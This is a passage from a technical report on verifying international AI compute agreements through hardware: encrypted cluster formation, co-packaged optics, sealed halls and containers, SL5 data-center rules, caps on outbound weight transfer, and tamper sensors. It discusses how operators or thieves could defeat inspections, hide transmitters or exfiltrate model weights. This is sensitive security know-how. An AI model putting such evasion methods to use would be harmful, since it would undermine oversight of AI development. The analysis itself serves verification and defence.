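4. The guarantee processor generates a random session key and loads it into the hardware that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts a copy of the session key for each approved recipient and sends the copies out.
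6. The recipients decrypt their copies and can check that the sender has approval too.
7. They load the session key into the hardware that decrypts incoming data.

The authority would cap a cluster at 1,000 accelerators by refusing to approve a map with more. It would have to count every device that data could reach, whether directly or through other devices. If it only limited each accelerator to 100 direct contacts, an operator could still chain together any number of accelerators.

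The local table works in an isolated data center, but the guarantee processors would then have to enforce the cap themselves. The accelerator's manufacturer would normally supply the table. For an international agreement, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the manufacturing process publish its own, so that outsiders can compare the tables.

Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, which is efficient because AI workloads often send the same data to many devices. An attacker who compromised one recipient could read everything sent with its senders' session keys and impersonate those senders. Senders could make impersonation harder by occasionally signing a summary of their recent messages with their private keys, but the attacker could still read the data.

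### Fixed sets

In 2024, the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, proposed a simpler way to limit clusters, called a "fixed set". Each accelerator could communicate at high speed with a fixed group of others, but only slowly with anything outside the group. The idea was to let companies export chips that buyers couldn't combine into a supercomputer.

A fixed set needs no authority to approve each new cluster, so it suits chips that the verifier may never see again. But replacing a broken accelerator means changing the set, and anyone who can authorise that change could also help an operator build a larger set. Encrypted cluster formation handles repairs and new workloads more easily, but it depends on an authority or table that must stay trustworthy for years.

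The speed limit on the outside connection is also hard to set. Suppose several fixed sets train copies of a 70-billion-parameter model and exchange 140-gigabyte updates once an hour. At one gigabyte per second, sending an update takes 140 seconds, or about 4% of the hour. At 10 megabytes per second, it takes almost four hours, which rules out this schedule, but the operator could compress the updates or exchange them less often. A speed limit alone therefore does little to hinder distributed training unless it is very strict, and then it would interfere with ordinary uses such as loading training data.

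### Switches that do arithmetic

A switch that only forwards data has to read the address on each message but doesn't need to decrypt the contents. If the operator tampers with the switch, it can at worst lose, delay or misdirect encrypted data.

Some switches also add up numbers as they pass through, which reduces traffic. In a common all-reduce method where the switch does no adding, each of 72 accelerators sends almost twice the size of its own results. If the switch does the adding, each accelerator sends its results once and gets the total back.

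Since the switch has to decrypt the data before adding it up, Petrie and Aarne would make it a flexHEG device with its own keys. It would need the same physical protection as an accelerator.

An NVLink switch chip may need even more protection than an accelerator. Each switch chip in a Vera Rubin rack connects to all 72 accelerators, so an attacker who compromised one could obtain the session keys of every accelerator in the rack. The danger comes from these keys rather than from hidden computation in the switch, since Chu and colleagues put each switch chip's arithmetic speed at 3.6 × 10^12 operations per second, about 1/5,000 of a Rubin accelerator's eight-bit speed.

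Designers could instead leave the switches untrusted and have the accelerators do all the adding. A related feature, in which the NVLink switch copies one message to many GPUs, is already unavailable under confidential computing on Blackwell, and Asad and Grunseid had to use software that works without it. Leaving the switches untrusted is safer for a verifier if they are outside the boundary. If a rack enclosure already protects them, there is less reason to give up the speed of adding in the switches.

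### Network cards

Network cards are well placed to enforce rules on traffic between racks, and many already have programmable processors and hardware that can encrypt up to 800 gigabits per second. Amazon's Nitro system uses network cards to isolate cloud customers from one another, and Amazon replaces the standard cards in its NVL72 racks with its own.

NVLink traffic bypasses the network cards, so a network card in an NVL72 could limit which racks work together but not which of the 72 accelerators within a rack do. It therefore couldn't enforce a cap below 72 accelerators. In a server with eight accelerators, the lowest cap it could enforce would be eight.

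The card also has to be inside the tamper boundary, or the operator could replace it with an ordinary one. NVIDIA's latest design makes this harder. In a GB200 tray, the network cards are attached to the same board as the accelerators, but in a Vera Rubin tray they are on separate modules at the front. Data reaches them from the CPU over about half a metre of circuit board. If encryption started at the network card, the data would be unprotected along that path, so the boundary would have to enclose the whole server.

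Starting encryption in the accelerator would solve this, but the network card could then check only the data's destination. Confidential computing also blocks network cards from reading GPU memory directly, so data for another server has to go through the host. An emerging standard called TDISP would let a network card and a GPU both join the protected environment and exchange data directly, but the system that Asad and Grunseid tested doesn't support it yet.

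Vera Rubin also has a possible central control point, NVIDIA's BlueField-4 card, which can manage all eight cluster network cards in a tray without involving the host CPU. A regulator could then check 18 devices in a rack instead of 144. Chu and colleagues expect most of the largest cloud companies to leave this card out because it is expensive and they have their own alternatives. Petrie and Aarne expect a similar problem with flexHEG network cards, since these companies already have custom systems for managing and encrypting their networks.

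### Where light replaces copper

NVIDIA's current racks use copper for NVLink and mostly optical fibre for connections between racks. Copper is cheap and reliable over a metre or so, but fast electrical signals fade quickly over longer distances. *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* (2026) gives a length of a few millimetres to several metres for scale-up links such as NVLink. Scale-out links between racks range from one metre to two kilometres, or up to ten kilometres on a large campus.

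Each end of a fibre normally plugs into a transceiver, a small removable module that converts electrical signals into light and back. Co-packaged optics moves this conversion into the chip's package. This shortens the electrical path from inches to millimetres and removes the need for retimers, the chips that clean up a weakened signal (Rojas, 2026, *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*).

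NVIDIA solders the optical parts into the switch's package and attaches the fibres with a detachable connector. The lasers are in separate modules that supply steady light, and the optical parts inside the package add the data to it. According to *Spectrum-X Photonics*, a technical reference page, NVIDIA's 144-port InfiniBand switch has 18 laser modules, each serving eight ports.

Network cards still use transceivers even when the switches have co-packaged optics. A simple two-layer network for 10,000 accelerators might have 10,000 fibres from network cards to the first layer of switches and another 10,000 from there to the second layer. With ordinary switches, that takes 40,000 transceivers, one at each end of every fibre. Co-packaged optics in the switches would remove 30,000 of them and leave the 10,000 on the network cards.

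### What ships in late 2026

Co-packaged optics is now sold commercially, but only in switches for the scale-out network. The cloud company Lambda started using NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches of this type in June 2026. On 16 November, it announced that they connect more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs at its site in Quebec.

NVIDIA's Ethernet version is also in full production, and early adopters include Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production With 4x Fewer Lasers*. The largest model has 512 ports of 800 gigabits per second. Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*, citing the analysts TrendForce, reported in July that Broadcom is also shipping a switch with co-packaged optics in limited numbers. TrendForce warned that manufacturing capacity and the share of usable optical parts could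 limit growth. In February, Chu and colleagues expected the version of NVIDIA's new Ethernet switch with ordinary transceivers to be more common.

Optics beside the accelerator are further from deployment. In October, NVIDIA showed a prototype that puts the optical parts on the same interposer as the computing chips. It is intended for systems after 2028, according to *Nvidia unveils optical interposer chip prototype for future AI servers* (Rojas, 2026).

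### Does co-packaged optics help a verifier?

The main benefit of co-packaged optics is that the operator has fewer removable parts that handle data. A transceiver sits at the edge of the switch, where a technician can swap it in seconds, and a verifier would have to check that each replacement only converted signals. With co-packaged optics, the electrical signals stay inside the switch's package, and the laser modules that technicians still replace carry no data.

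Fewer failures would also mean fewer repair visits for inspectors to supervise. NVIDIA says its Ethernet version goes ten times as long between incidents. But when a soldered optical part does fail, technicians may have to replace much more of the switch. Yi and Wilkerson (2026), in *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics*, argue that ease of servicing will help decide whether the technology spreads widely. If whole switches need replacing, each repair would let the operator bring in a large, complicated device that is hard to inspect.

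The main disadvantage of co-packaged optics is that it removes the transceiver slot, a convenient place for the verifier's own equipment. Transceivers follow common standards, so a trusted company could in principle make one that also encrypted or recorded traffic and fit an ordinary switch without the switch maker's help. Without the slot, the verifier could still monitor the fibre, but it would need a separate device to convert the light into electrical signals, which would bring back some of the cost and power use that co-packaged optics saves.

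Whether this is a good trade depends on whom the verifier trusts. A US regulator that trusts NVIDIA gains from having more of the link sealed inside NVIDIA's package, while a rival state that distrusts NVIDIA loses a chance to check the traffic independently. For now the loss is small, because the network cards still have removable transceivers and every connection from an accelerator to the cluster network passes through one.

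Optics could matter much more once it reaches NVLink. Chen (2026) reports in *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave* that NVIDIA now plans to use switches with co-packaged optics in the scale-up network too. Copper's short reach is a large part of why NVIDIA's fastest links stay inside one rack. With fibre, a group of accelerators that works almost as one machine could spread across many racks. At Rubin's speeds, each accelerator could then send as much as 2,000 gigabytes per second out of its rack, up from 200, and sealing the rack would no longer remove the verifier's need to encrypt NVLink.

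## The sealed hall or container

A hall boundary treats a whole room, or a shipping container full of racks, as one protected unit. It encloses everything the smaller boundaries do, plus the switches between racks and any spare parts stored there. When accelerators that share a fast network fill several racks, only a hall boundary keeps that whole network inside. Power, coolant, people and connections to other sites still cross the boundary.

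Large data centers already have locks, cameras and guards, but the operator controls all of them. If a technician removed four accelerators on the operator's orders, the badge record and the footage would stay on the operator's computers, and the verifier would never know.

A hall boundary needs evidence the operator can't secretly alter. The verifier could apply its own seals and record what each one looks like. Door sensors could sign their readings with protected keys and send them to the verifier immediately, so that nobody could delete an entry later. A gap in the records would justify sending an inspector.

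*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites the precedent of START, a nuclear arms treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to monitor the perimeters and exits of certain missile plants. The paper estimates that a similar system for data centers could be ready in under two years, and that existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them. Inside the building, inspectors would more likely install their own cameras, pointed at the chips. But an accelerator is much easier to hide than a missile, so the checks at the door would have to be more thorough.

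### Inspecting the hall together

Harack and colleagues propose that both sides first check the building against its plans and confirm that every machine has the expected model, configuration and connections. After this intensive first inspection, inspectors would return when the operator wanted to change hardware, when the verifier demanded a visit, and at random times. Ansari considers physical inspection usable today but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring, so sensors have to cover the time between visits.

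The sensors could include ordinary and infrared cameras, acoustic detectors, radar and accelerometers. Harack and colleagues argue that a well-designed system would have no effect on the operator's security, because it would detect tampering without detecting what the chips compute. This seems too optimistic, since they also cite evidence that power readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak data from a GPU, even with confidential computing on. The verifier might have to settle for averaged readings, which are safer for the operator but less likely to reveal a brief intrusion.

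The verifier could also send each machine a cryptographic challenge every few seconds. A machine that someone had switched off and opened would miss several. As with location checks, though, a missed reply is ambiguous without other evidence, such as camera footage.

### A digital perimeter

Watching the doors doesn't help if the operator can send data out over a cable. Harack and colleagues define a digital perimeter as a boundary that data can't cross without the verifier noticing, and describe four ways to build one:

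| Approach | What happens at the edge of the hall | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | No signals pass. Couriers carry encrypted files and deliver the keys separately | The verifier's own sensors can't report to the outside either |
| Network verification | A gateway records a cryptographic commitment to everything that passes | The operator can hide information inside permitted data |
| Cryptographic boundary | A gateway encrypts all output with one key from each side, so neither side can read it alone | Some output, such as answers to users, has to leave in readable form |
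| Network verification with a cryptographic boundary | The gateway does both | Both sides have to trust more equipment |

The cryptographic boundary gives the verifier considerable leverage, because the verifier could withhold its key until the operator had shown that a newly trained model followed the rules. If the agreement collapsed before then, the operator might never recover the model and would have to train it again. An operator would probably want the same power over the verifier's models before accepting this arrangement.

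All four approaches assume that the hall has no other way to communicate, which is very hard to prove. Inspectors can find and monitor the main network cables, but they would also have to show that nothing else in the building could transmit a signal. Harack and colleagues warn that this is getting harder as transmitters shrink, and that someone could bring one in after the inspection, perhaps with a small drone. They want building designs, tamper-evident packaging and monitoring to account for this, and recommend a digital perimeter alongside other checks.

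*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests one such check, in which tamper-evident network taps could upload data to a cluster and test whether most of its memory contained that data at a given time. Memory full of random numbers or a declared model would have little room for an undeclared one. The taps would go on the connections between servers or groups of servers, which are easier to modify than the links between chips.

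### The verification facility and the secret container

Some hardware needs closer examination than inspectors can give it in a working data center. If the verifier tests a machine in its own laboratory, the operator may worry that the verifier added something before returning it, and the verifier has the same worry if the operator has the machine last. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a hardware verification facility, a secure building where engineers from both sides examine the equipment together. Taking turns could also work if the tests were quick and cheap and a random process decided who tested next and when testing ended.

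The facility would also let a verifier check a data center without knowing where it is. This could matter to a military, which won't want a rival to know where its computers are. In the proposal, both sides would verify the hardware at the facility and seal it in a standard shipping container, which the operator could then take anywhere. Sensors and protected keys inside would keep reporting to the verifier through the operator's network, which would hide the container's location. If contact stopped for longer than an agreed number of seconds, the operator would have to bring the container back for inspection.

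Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative and raise three problems with it. The first is that sensor data, such as the exact time of a vibration or radio pulse, could reveal the container's location to the verifier. Shielding, less precise sensors and deliberately blurred timestamps would help. The parties could also process the readings only with software that both had examined, so that the verifier would receive a conclusion instead of raw data.

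A container full of current hardware might be hard to hide. Ten NVL72 racks side by side would fit in half the length of a 40-foot container, but they would draw about 1.2 megawatts and give off as much heat. The operator would also need to hide the power supply and the cooling equipment.

The second problem is downtime, because nobody can repair the hardware without breaking the seal. Harack and colleagues suggest including spare capacity and designing the system to keep working as parts fail. If 5% of the container's 720 accelerators failed each year, it would lose 36 in the first year, which seems tolerable. But if each failure disabled a whole four-accelerator tray, the loss could reach 144, or 20%. The benefit of a sealed container therefore depends heavily on how well the rest of a tray can keep running after one chip fails.

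The third problem is that a military may refuse to provide detailed records of what its computers do, even in encrypted form. Less specific information could still be useful. For example, states could agree to use containers only for running models and to train the models in large data centers at known locations, where inspectors could monitor development more closely.

### The SL5 building rules

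The most specific published rules for a hall come from people trying to protect AI companies from spies. Security Level 5 (SL5), a term from a 2024 RAND report, means security that could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the world's most capable hackers. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, imagine an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their preliminary draft, published in March, borrows heavily from the rules for rooms where US intelligence staff handle secret material. Besides security features in the accelerators themselves, it calls for the following:

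- **Walls:** The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. There are no windows unless a safety code requires them, and openings for pipes and ducts can't leave a gap in the protection.
- **Room shielding:** The room blocks radio signals, and dedicated equipment smooths its power use so that nobody can extract information from the power lines.
- **Doors:** Every entrance has a small vestibule with interlocking doors, which stops people from following someone else in.
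- **Two-person access:** Two people with the company's highest clearance have to be present at all times. Everyone else needs an escort, including suppliers' technicians.
- **Shielded racks:** Racks that process protected models have their own shielding, which weakens signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.
- **Outbound cap:** Hardware limits how fast data can leave the "Weight Enclave", the isolated part of the network where machines have direct access to model weights.

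The shielding partly addresses Harack and colleagues' concern about hidden transmitters. Inspectors wouldn't need to find every device that could transmit if they could show that no signal would get through the wall. They would still need to check the cables and pipes, and retest the shielding after any building work.

### How long would a stolen model take to leave?

The outbound cap is meant to work even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the theft. It relies on model weights being very large. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* describes frontier weights as terabyte-scale, so a person can't memorise them as they could an algorithm or an idea.

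Thiergart and colleagues leave the cap's value open because it should depend on the size of the model and the threat. The table below uses a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, which takes one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. The transfer time is the number of bits divided by the cap. The last column assumes ordinary text needs about four bytes per token, the unit in which language models write.

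| Outbound cap | Time to send the model | Text the cap allows, in tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 3,100 |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 31,000 |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 310,000 |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 31 million |

A cap of one megabit per second looks practical for a company that mainly uses its model for internal research. It would let about 600 copies of the model each write 50 tokens per second. Serving millions of customers would take a much higher cap, at which the weights could be stolen within hours. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by processing results inside the enclave, for example by removing a model's reasoning before sending its answer.

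The 93 days could also shrink. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would cut the time to 46 days. If ten halls held copies of the model and each leaked a different tenth, the uncompressed weights would be out in nine days, so a company would need to set the cap for all its halls together. But a thief who could use only a tenth of the connection, because legitimate traffic took the rest, would need two and a half years.

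A cap this low would also make it harder for an operator to secretly combine several halls for one training run. At one megabit per second, a 140-gigabyte update like the one in the fixed-set example would take 13 days to send. To send one every hour, the operator would have to compress each update about 300-fold. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap might make training across several sites infeasible. They speculate that some kinds of training could use updates delivered once a day on encrypted drives.

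Those drives are the cap's main weakness. Thiergart and colleagues require physical media for any transfer too large for the cap, and a drive that holds a terabyte fits in a pocket. A company can use its own guards to control who takes drives out, but if the company is the suspect, the cap provides little protection unless the verifier checks for drives at the door.

### When the owner is the suspect

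SL5 protects a company's models from outsiders and disloyal employees. It relies on the company's security staff, who could let anyone in if their employer told them to. The table shows how much each provision would help a verifier who suspected the operator, and what would have to change.

| SL5 provision | Does it still help? | What the verifier would need |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous walls | Yes | Access during construction, and later checks for new openings |
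| Shielding of rooms and racks | Yes | Its own measurements of the shielding, and an approved cable for its sensors |
| Interlocked doors | Partly | Its own record of each person and object that passes, including when someone overrides the lock |
| Two-person access | Not if the operator employs both people | The right to choose one of them |
| Intrusion alarms | Not if only the operator receives them | A direct signal that the operator can't switch off |
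| Outbound cap | Partly | A sealed limiter that both sides have inspected, and checks on drives leaving the building |
| Approval by the company's own security officer | No | Joint approval, or an inspector both sides accept |

The most reliable provisions are physical features that an inspector can measure. Provisions that depend on people work only if some of those people answer to the verifier. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a company's approval of its own building gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation, even when that approval is used for its original purpose.

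One rule in the SL5 draft could obstruct a verifier. To prevent eavesdropping, it bans wireless devices and conferencing equipment, such as cameras and microphones, from the protected rooms. The inspectors' cameras would need an explicit exception, and the operator would want to control what they could film.

Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building, whether the racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding, and how far separate protected rooms can share power, cooling and fire suppression. A separate building gives a verifier fewer shared pipes and cables to check. Isolating each rack would keep a technician working on one rack away from the others, but doing this for thousands of racks would be much more expensive.

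### What NIST has covered so far

The US government has started work on its own guidance. On 27 July 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), with comments due by 25 September. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* finds that AI data centers lack established security standards and best practices of their own. It reviews threats to the computing environment, including malicious firmware, attacks through the management controller and theft by insiders. It also counts AI agents as insiders, because they act autonomously within the system.

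The draft offers little help with a hall boundary because Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to a related initiative. They mention that some high-security data centers can limit the speed of their gateways, but they don't propose a figure. They also recommend designing data centers to provide continuous compliance results, partly to build trust with exporters. Without rules for the building, an exporter would have good reason to question those results.

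The draft is voluntary for private companies, but the law firm Wiley Rein notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that earlier NIST publications have become conditions of government contracts. If the related initiative produces rules for buildings, they could spread the same way. Those rules would probably protect the owner, as SL5 does, so a verifier would still have to negotiate its own access.

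Even a well-protected hall may contain only part of a training run. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects data centers in different places with dedicated optical fibre to train a model together in nearly real time. A verifier would have to monitor that fibre as well as each building. A cap on outbound data as strict as the one SL5 envisages would make such a link useless for training.

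### People, tools and parts

The best argument for a hall boundary is that it can work with the chips companies already own. Nobody has to redesign an accelerator, wait years for new chips to replace the old ones, or find a way to remove a kilowatt of heat from a small sealed box. Technicians can also replace a failed part without breaking the boundary, as long as the spare is already inside and the failed part stays inside until an inspector has checked it.

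But the people who make those repairs are also the greatest danger to the boundary. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in the largest AI data centers fails "daily, sometimes hourly". If 5% of the accelerators in a hall of 100,000 failed each year, technicians would replace about 14 a day and also fix broken cables, drives and pumps. Each technician would have tools and a legitimate reason to open a server. Someone who altered a machine during a repair would already be inside the boundary, so sensors on the walls and doors would show nothing unusual.

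The verifier could send an inspector to every repair. If each of the 14 daily accelerator replacements took an hour, inspectors would spend 14 hours a day on them, which a small team could cover. Harack and colleagues say that someone still needs to study how much this would slow operations. Attention may be a bigger problem than staffing, since an inspector who has watched a thousand legitimate repairs could easily miss something in the next one. The operator would also have to accept foreign inspectors next to its most valuable machines.

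How serious this is depends on the rule being enforced. An operator that wanted 1,000 accelerators for a secret cluster and removed four at a time would need 250 trips. If each trip independently had only a 1% chance of detection, the verifier would have a 92% chance of catching at least one. But someone could carry out model weights or a signing key in a single trip, with a 99% chance of avoiding detection. A hall boundary, like random inspections of sealed accelerators, is therefore much better for enforcing limits on large training runs than for protecting secrets.

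A sealed hall also depends on the operator continuing to cooperate. A state that leaves an agreement can expel the inspectors and keep using every accelerator in the hall, because ordinary chips have no built-in mechanism to stop it. Harack and colleagues suggest giving each side more to lose by leaving. Some of each side's computing would move to a data center in a neutral country, which both sides would monitor and neither could enter alone. They initially want such a site for checking records and models, and they think construction could start immediately, although there are no publicly known robust solutions to the security problems yet. The host country could still seize the building by force. Moving large amounts of computing there would also require new construction and the operator's consent, so it would be a much bigger step than sealing an existing hall.

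## How the size of a boundary changes sensing, repair and the yield of a breach

Sealing one hall takes much less new engineering than sealing thousands of packages, but a single breach then exposes every accelerator inside. Petrie and Aarne describe this trade-off for enclosures of every size. They expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design and deploy, especially if they match standard tray or rack dimensions, because they don't have to fit tightly around a particular accelerator. But a larger enclosure has more surface where a flaw could go unnoticed, and it contains more parts that can fail, so technicians need to open it more often.

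To see how large these effects are, suppose a cluster has 100 GB200 NVL72 racks, with 7,200 accelerators in total. As in the example of accelerators removed from a hall, the operator wants 1,000 accelerators and each breach has a 1% chance of detection.

| Boundary | Units to seal | Accelerators per breach | Breaches needed for 1,000 | Chance of detecting at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package | 7,200 | 1 | 1,000 | Over 99.99% |
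| Board | 3,600 | 2 | 500 | 99% |
| Tray | 1,800 | 4 | 250 | 92% |
| Rack | 100 | 72 | 14 | 13% |
| Hall | 1 | 7,200 | 1 | 1% |

A 1% chance of noticing each breach is too low for the hall, which can have guards and cameras. But a larger boundary needs much better sensing because there are fewer breaches to notice. To match the 92% chance of noticing at least one tray breach, the verifier would need a 16% chance of noticing each rack breach, or a 92% chance of noticing the one breach of the hall.

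Small units lose this advantage when a single stolen key or copy of the weights would defeat the rule.

### Meshes around small parts

A mesh of conductive tracks, one of the sensors proposed for flexHEG, reliably detects only holes so wide that they must damage a track. In *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, Immler, Obermaier and colleagues made covers 14 centimetres square from ordinary flexible circuit board. The tracks and the gaps between them are 0.1 millimetres wide, so a hole 0.3 millimetres across has to cut at least one track in each of the two sensing layers.

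The device measures the capacitance (the ability to store charge) between the layers and derives a secret key from 128 readings, so the mesh can protect the key without a battery. In tests, a single 0.3-millimetre hole changed at least 23 of the readings enough to spoil their contribution to the key.

Small errors also occur when nobody has touched the cover. At room temperature, up to 0.1% of readings were wrong on average. Without correction, at least one of the 128 readings could be wrong in as many as 12% of start-ups. The device can correct some errors, so these figures aren't false-alarm rates.

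If the device corrects too many errors, it could also correct the damage from a hole and keep operating normally, but if it corrects too few, a hot day could destroy the key. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) analysed measurements from the same type of cover. Temperatures of up to 60 °C increased the standard deviation of the readings by 207 units, compared with 787 for a hole. The paper presented an error-correcting code designed to exploit this difference, but tested it only in simulation.

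Accelerators would be a harder environment for meshes than the security modules that use them today. Immler and colleagues note that IBM specified an operating range of only 10 to 35 °C for one of its battery-backed modules. Suppliers typically ship such modules in insulated boxes with gel packs because extreme conditions in transit make false alarms more likely.

Scaling a mesh up to a rack would be difficult. An NVL72 rack has a surface of about 8.7 square metres, equal to the area of 450 test covers. Immler and colleagues warn that fine tracks over a large area bring more manufacturing defects, which raise the cost. Wider tracks would be easier to make but would let larger holes go undetected. Garb and colleagues give a reading time of 50 milliseconds per cover, so reading 450 in turn would take over 20 seconds. A faster response would require many measuring circuits in parallel. The mesh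 would also have to fit around the rack's pipes and cables.

False alarms would also become more frequent with a larger boundary, and each would affect more hardware. Suppose each cover had a one-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm per year. With two covers around each package, the cluster would have one or two false alarms a year, each affecting one accelerator. With 450 covers around each rack, it would have about four, each affecting 72 accelerators. If the tamper response permanently disabled the hardware, the operator would lose more than 300 working accelerators a year with the rack boundary.

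### Radio inside a chassis

Radio can protect a larger and more complicated space than a mesh can. Two antennas inside a metal case measure how radio waves travel between them, and any object that enters or moves changes the signal. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) tested this on a running server measuring 45 by 76 by 9 centimetres. For ten days, a robot repeatedly inserted a 1-millimetre-thick needle 4 centimetres into the case while the processors alternated between idling and full load.

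With the alarm threshold set high enough to avoid false alarms, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. With radio chips that cost less than $5 each, it detected the needle at 90 to 108 positions. In an empty metal box, where there was much less interference, the more expensive equipment detected a needle only 0.1 millimetres thick.

These are good results, but all 117 positions were in the part of the server that the antennas covered well. Other components shadowed much of the rest, and Staat and colleagues found that detection was also weaker near the walls of the case. Covering the whole server would take more antennas, and perhaps a different layout.

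The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because Staat and colleagues chose the threshold using the same ten days of data. Even if they had fixed it beforehand, ten days without a false alarm on one server would be statistically compatible with a rate as high as 0.3 a day. At that rate, 1,800 trays would produce 540 false alarms a day. The true rate could be far lower, but only a much longer trial on many servers would show whether it is low enough.

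Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, tested the same idea in a desktop computer measuring 43 by 43 by 20.5 centimetres. They used a needle 0.3 millimetres thick and set the threshold to the highest value measured without the needle. The system detected all 250 insertions when it used 7 gigahertz of radio spectrum, but missed 77% when it used only 20 megahertz. Needing such a wide band is a practical problem because regulators reserve parts of it for other users.

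Shaygan Tabar and colleagues also installed a panel that changes how the case reflects radio waves. Its settings are secret, which makes the correct pattern harder to predict for someone who has practised on a replica. This would help against the kind of state operator that Cankaya assumes.

Unlike a mesh, a radio system can be used again after a repair. Once the technician has closed the case, the system records a new reference pattern and resumes monitoring. But the new pattern would include any change made during the repair, and the system would treat that change as normal. The verifier therefore needs an inspector present or some other evidence of what the technician did.

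Two antennas probably couldn't protect a whole rack, because each tray is a metal box that blocks much of the signal. Putting a pair in each of the 27 trays would take 2,700 pairs for the cluster, and they would be sensing each tray rather than the rack. Vera Rubin's compute trays have no fans, which removes one source of interference.

### Doors, cameras and seals

For a rack, door and tray sensors are more practical than looking for tiny holes, and an accelerometer could detect someone working on the frame. None of these would probably detect a small opening in a side panel.

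Cameras and motion detectors in a hall can track people and large objects, but a camera might record someone opening a server without showing what they changed inside.

Harack and colleagues suggest giving each kind of sensor its own root of trust, so that the operator would have to defeat all of them to hide tampering. But more sensors mean more false alarms. If a hall had 200 sensors and each gave one false alarm a year, guards would have to respond to one roughly every two days. Requiring two sensors to agree would reduce false alarms, but an intruder would then have to fool fewer sensors.

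The response to an alarm should also depend on the size of the boundary. Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the tamper response independently, so that an attacker can't defeat the system at a single point. This is reasonable when the response disables one accelerator. In a hall, a single faulty sensor could disable all 7,200 accelerators, so an alarm there should bring an inspector instead.

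Seals work on a boundary of any size and need no power. Sealing larger units means fewer seals to check, but technicians have to break and replace them more often.

### How often technicians need to get in

Suppose each accelerator has a 5% chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, and nothing else fails. The chance that a sealed unit gets through the year without a failure is 0.95 raised to the power of the number of accelerators inside. The middle column below shows the results.

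*ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites IBM's experience that 2% to 5% of hardware fails each month and that many failures require repair by the vendor. The right-hand column assumes that this rate applies to individual accelerators.

| Boundary | No failure in a year, at 5% a year | No failure in a year, at 2–5% a month |
|---|---|---|
| Package | 95% | 54–78% |
| Board | 90% | 29–62% |
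| Tray | 81% | 9–38% |
| Rack | 2.5% | Practically zero |
| Hall | Practically zero | Practically zero |

If IBM's rate applies to whole servers instead, a tray would have a 54% to 78% chance of going a year without a repair, and the chance that all 18 compute trays in a rack would do so is at most 1.3%. On either reading of the rate, almost every rack would need a repair within a year.

Crash counts are a poor substitute for repair counts because many crashes need only a restart, without opening anything. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives a peak average of 56.6 hours between failures for a cluster of 3,000 GPUs, or about 5 failures a year per 100 GPUs, which is close to the assumed 5%. But it also reports that Meta restarted a training run on 992 GPUs about every 14 hours, or 63 restarts a year per 100 GPUs.

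Network links also fail. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites Alibaba's finding that 0.057% of the links between network cards and their nearest switches fail each month. A rack with 72 such links would have a 39% chance of at least one failure in a year. Technicians could fix some of these failures by replacing a cable outside the enclosure, but a broken network card would be inside it.

With a 5% yearly failure rate, the cluster has 360 accelerator failures a year whatever the boundary. The boundary's size determines how many working accelerators each repair removes or exposes. A technician can replace a sealed package with another without opening it. Replacing a sealed board usually removes a working accelerator along with the broken one. With sealed trays, technicians would replace about 334 a year, containing nearly 1,000 working accelerators, and someone would have to repair the trays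 elsewhere or discard them. Opening a rack leaves the working accelerators in place but gives the technician a chance to interfere with up to 71 of them.

The operator could open racks less often by saving up repairs. Opening each rack twice a year would mean at most 200 visits instead of 360, with about 1.25% of the accelerators, on average, out of action awaiting repair. Fewer visits would also make it easier to have an inspector at each one. Petrie and Aarne want designers to work out such maintenance rules along with the enclosure.

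### Spares inside the seal

The spare capacity that Harack and colleagues suggest for sealed containers could also reduce repairs within boundaries of other sizes. Petrie and Aarne compare it to the spare memory that solid-state drives use to replace worn-out sections.

At a 5% yearly failure rate, a rack that needs only 64 of its 72 accelerators, leaving 11% as spares, has a 99% chance of getting through a year without a repair. A tray that needs three of its four accelerators has almost the same chance, but its single spare is 25% of the tray. The whole hall would need about 400 spares, less than 6% of its accelerators. Larger boundaries need proportionally fewer spares because the share of accelerators that fails varies less in a larger group.

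These figures are optimistic in several ways:

- **Longer periods:** The rack's chance of lasting three years with eight spares is only about 28%.
- **Shared parts:** If one failure disables all four accelerators in a tray, the chance of lasting one year drops from 99% to 32%.
- **Higher failure rates:** At IBM's rates, if they apply to accelerators and nobody repairs anything, a rack would lose roughly 15 to 33 of its 72 accelerators in a year.

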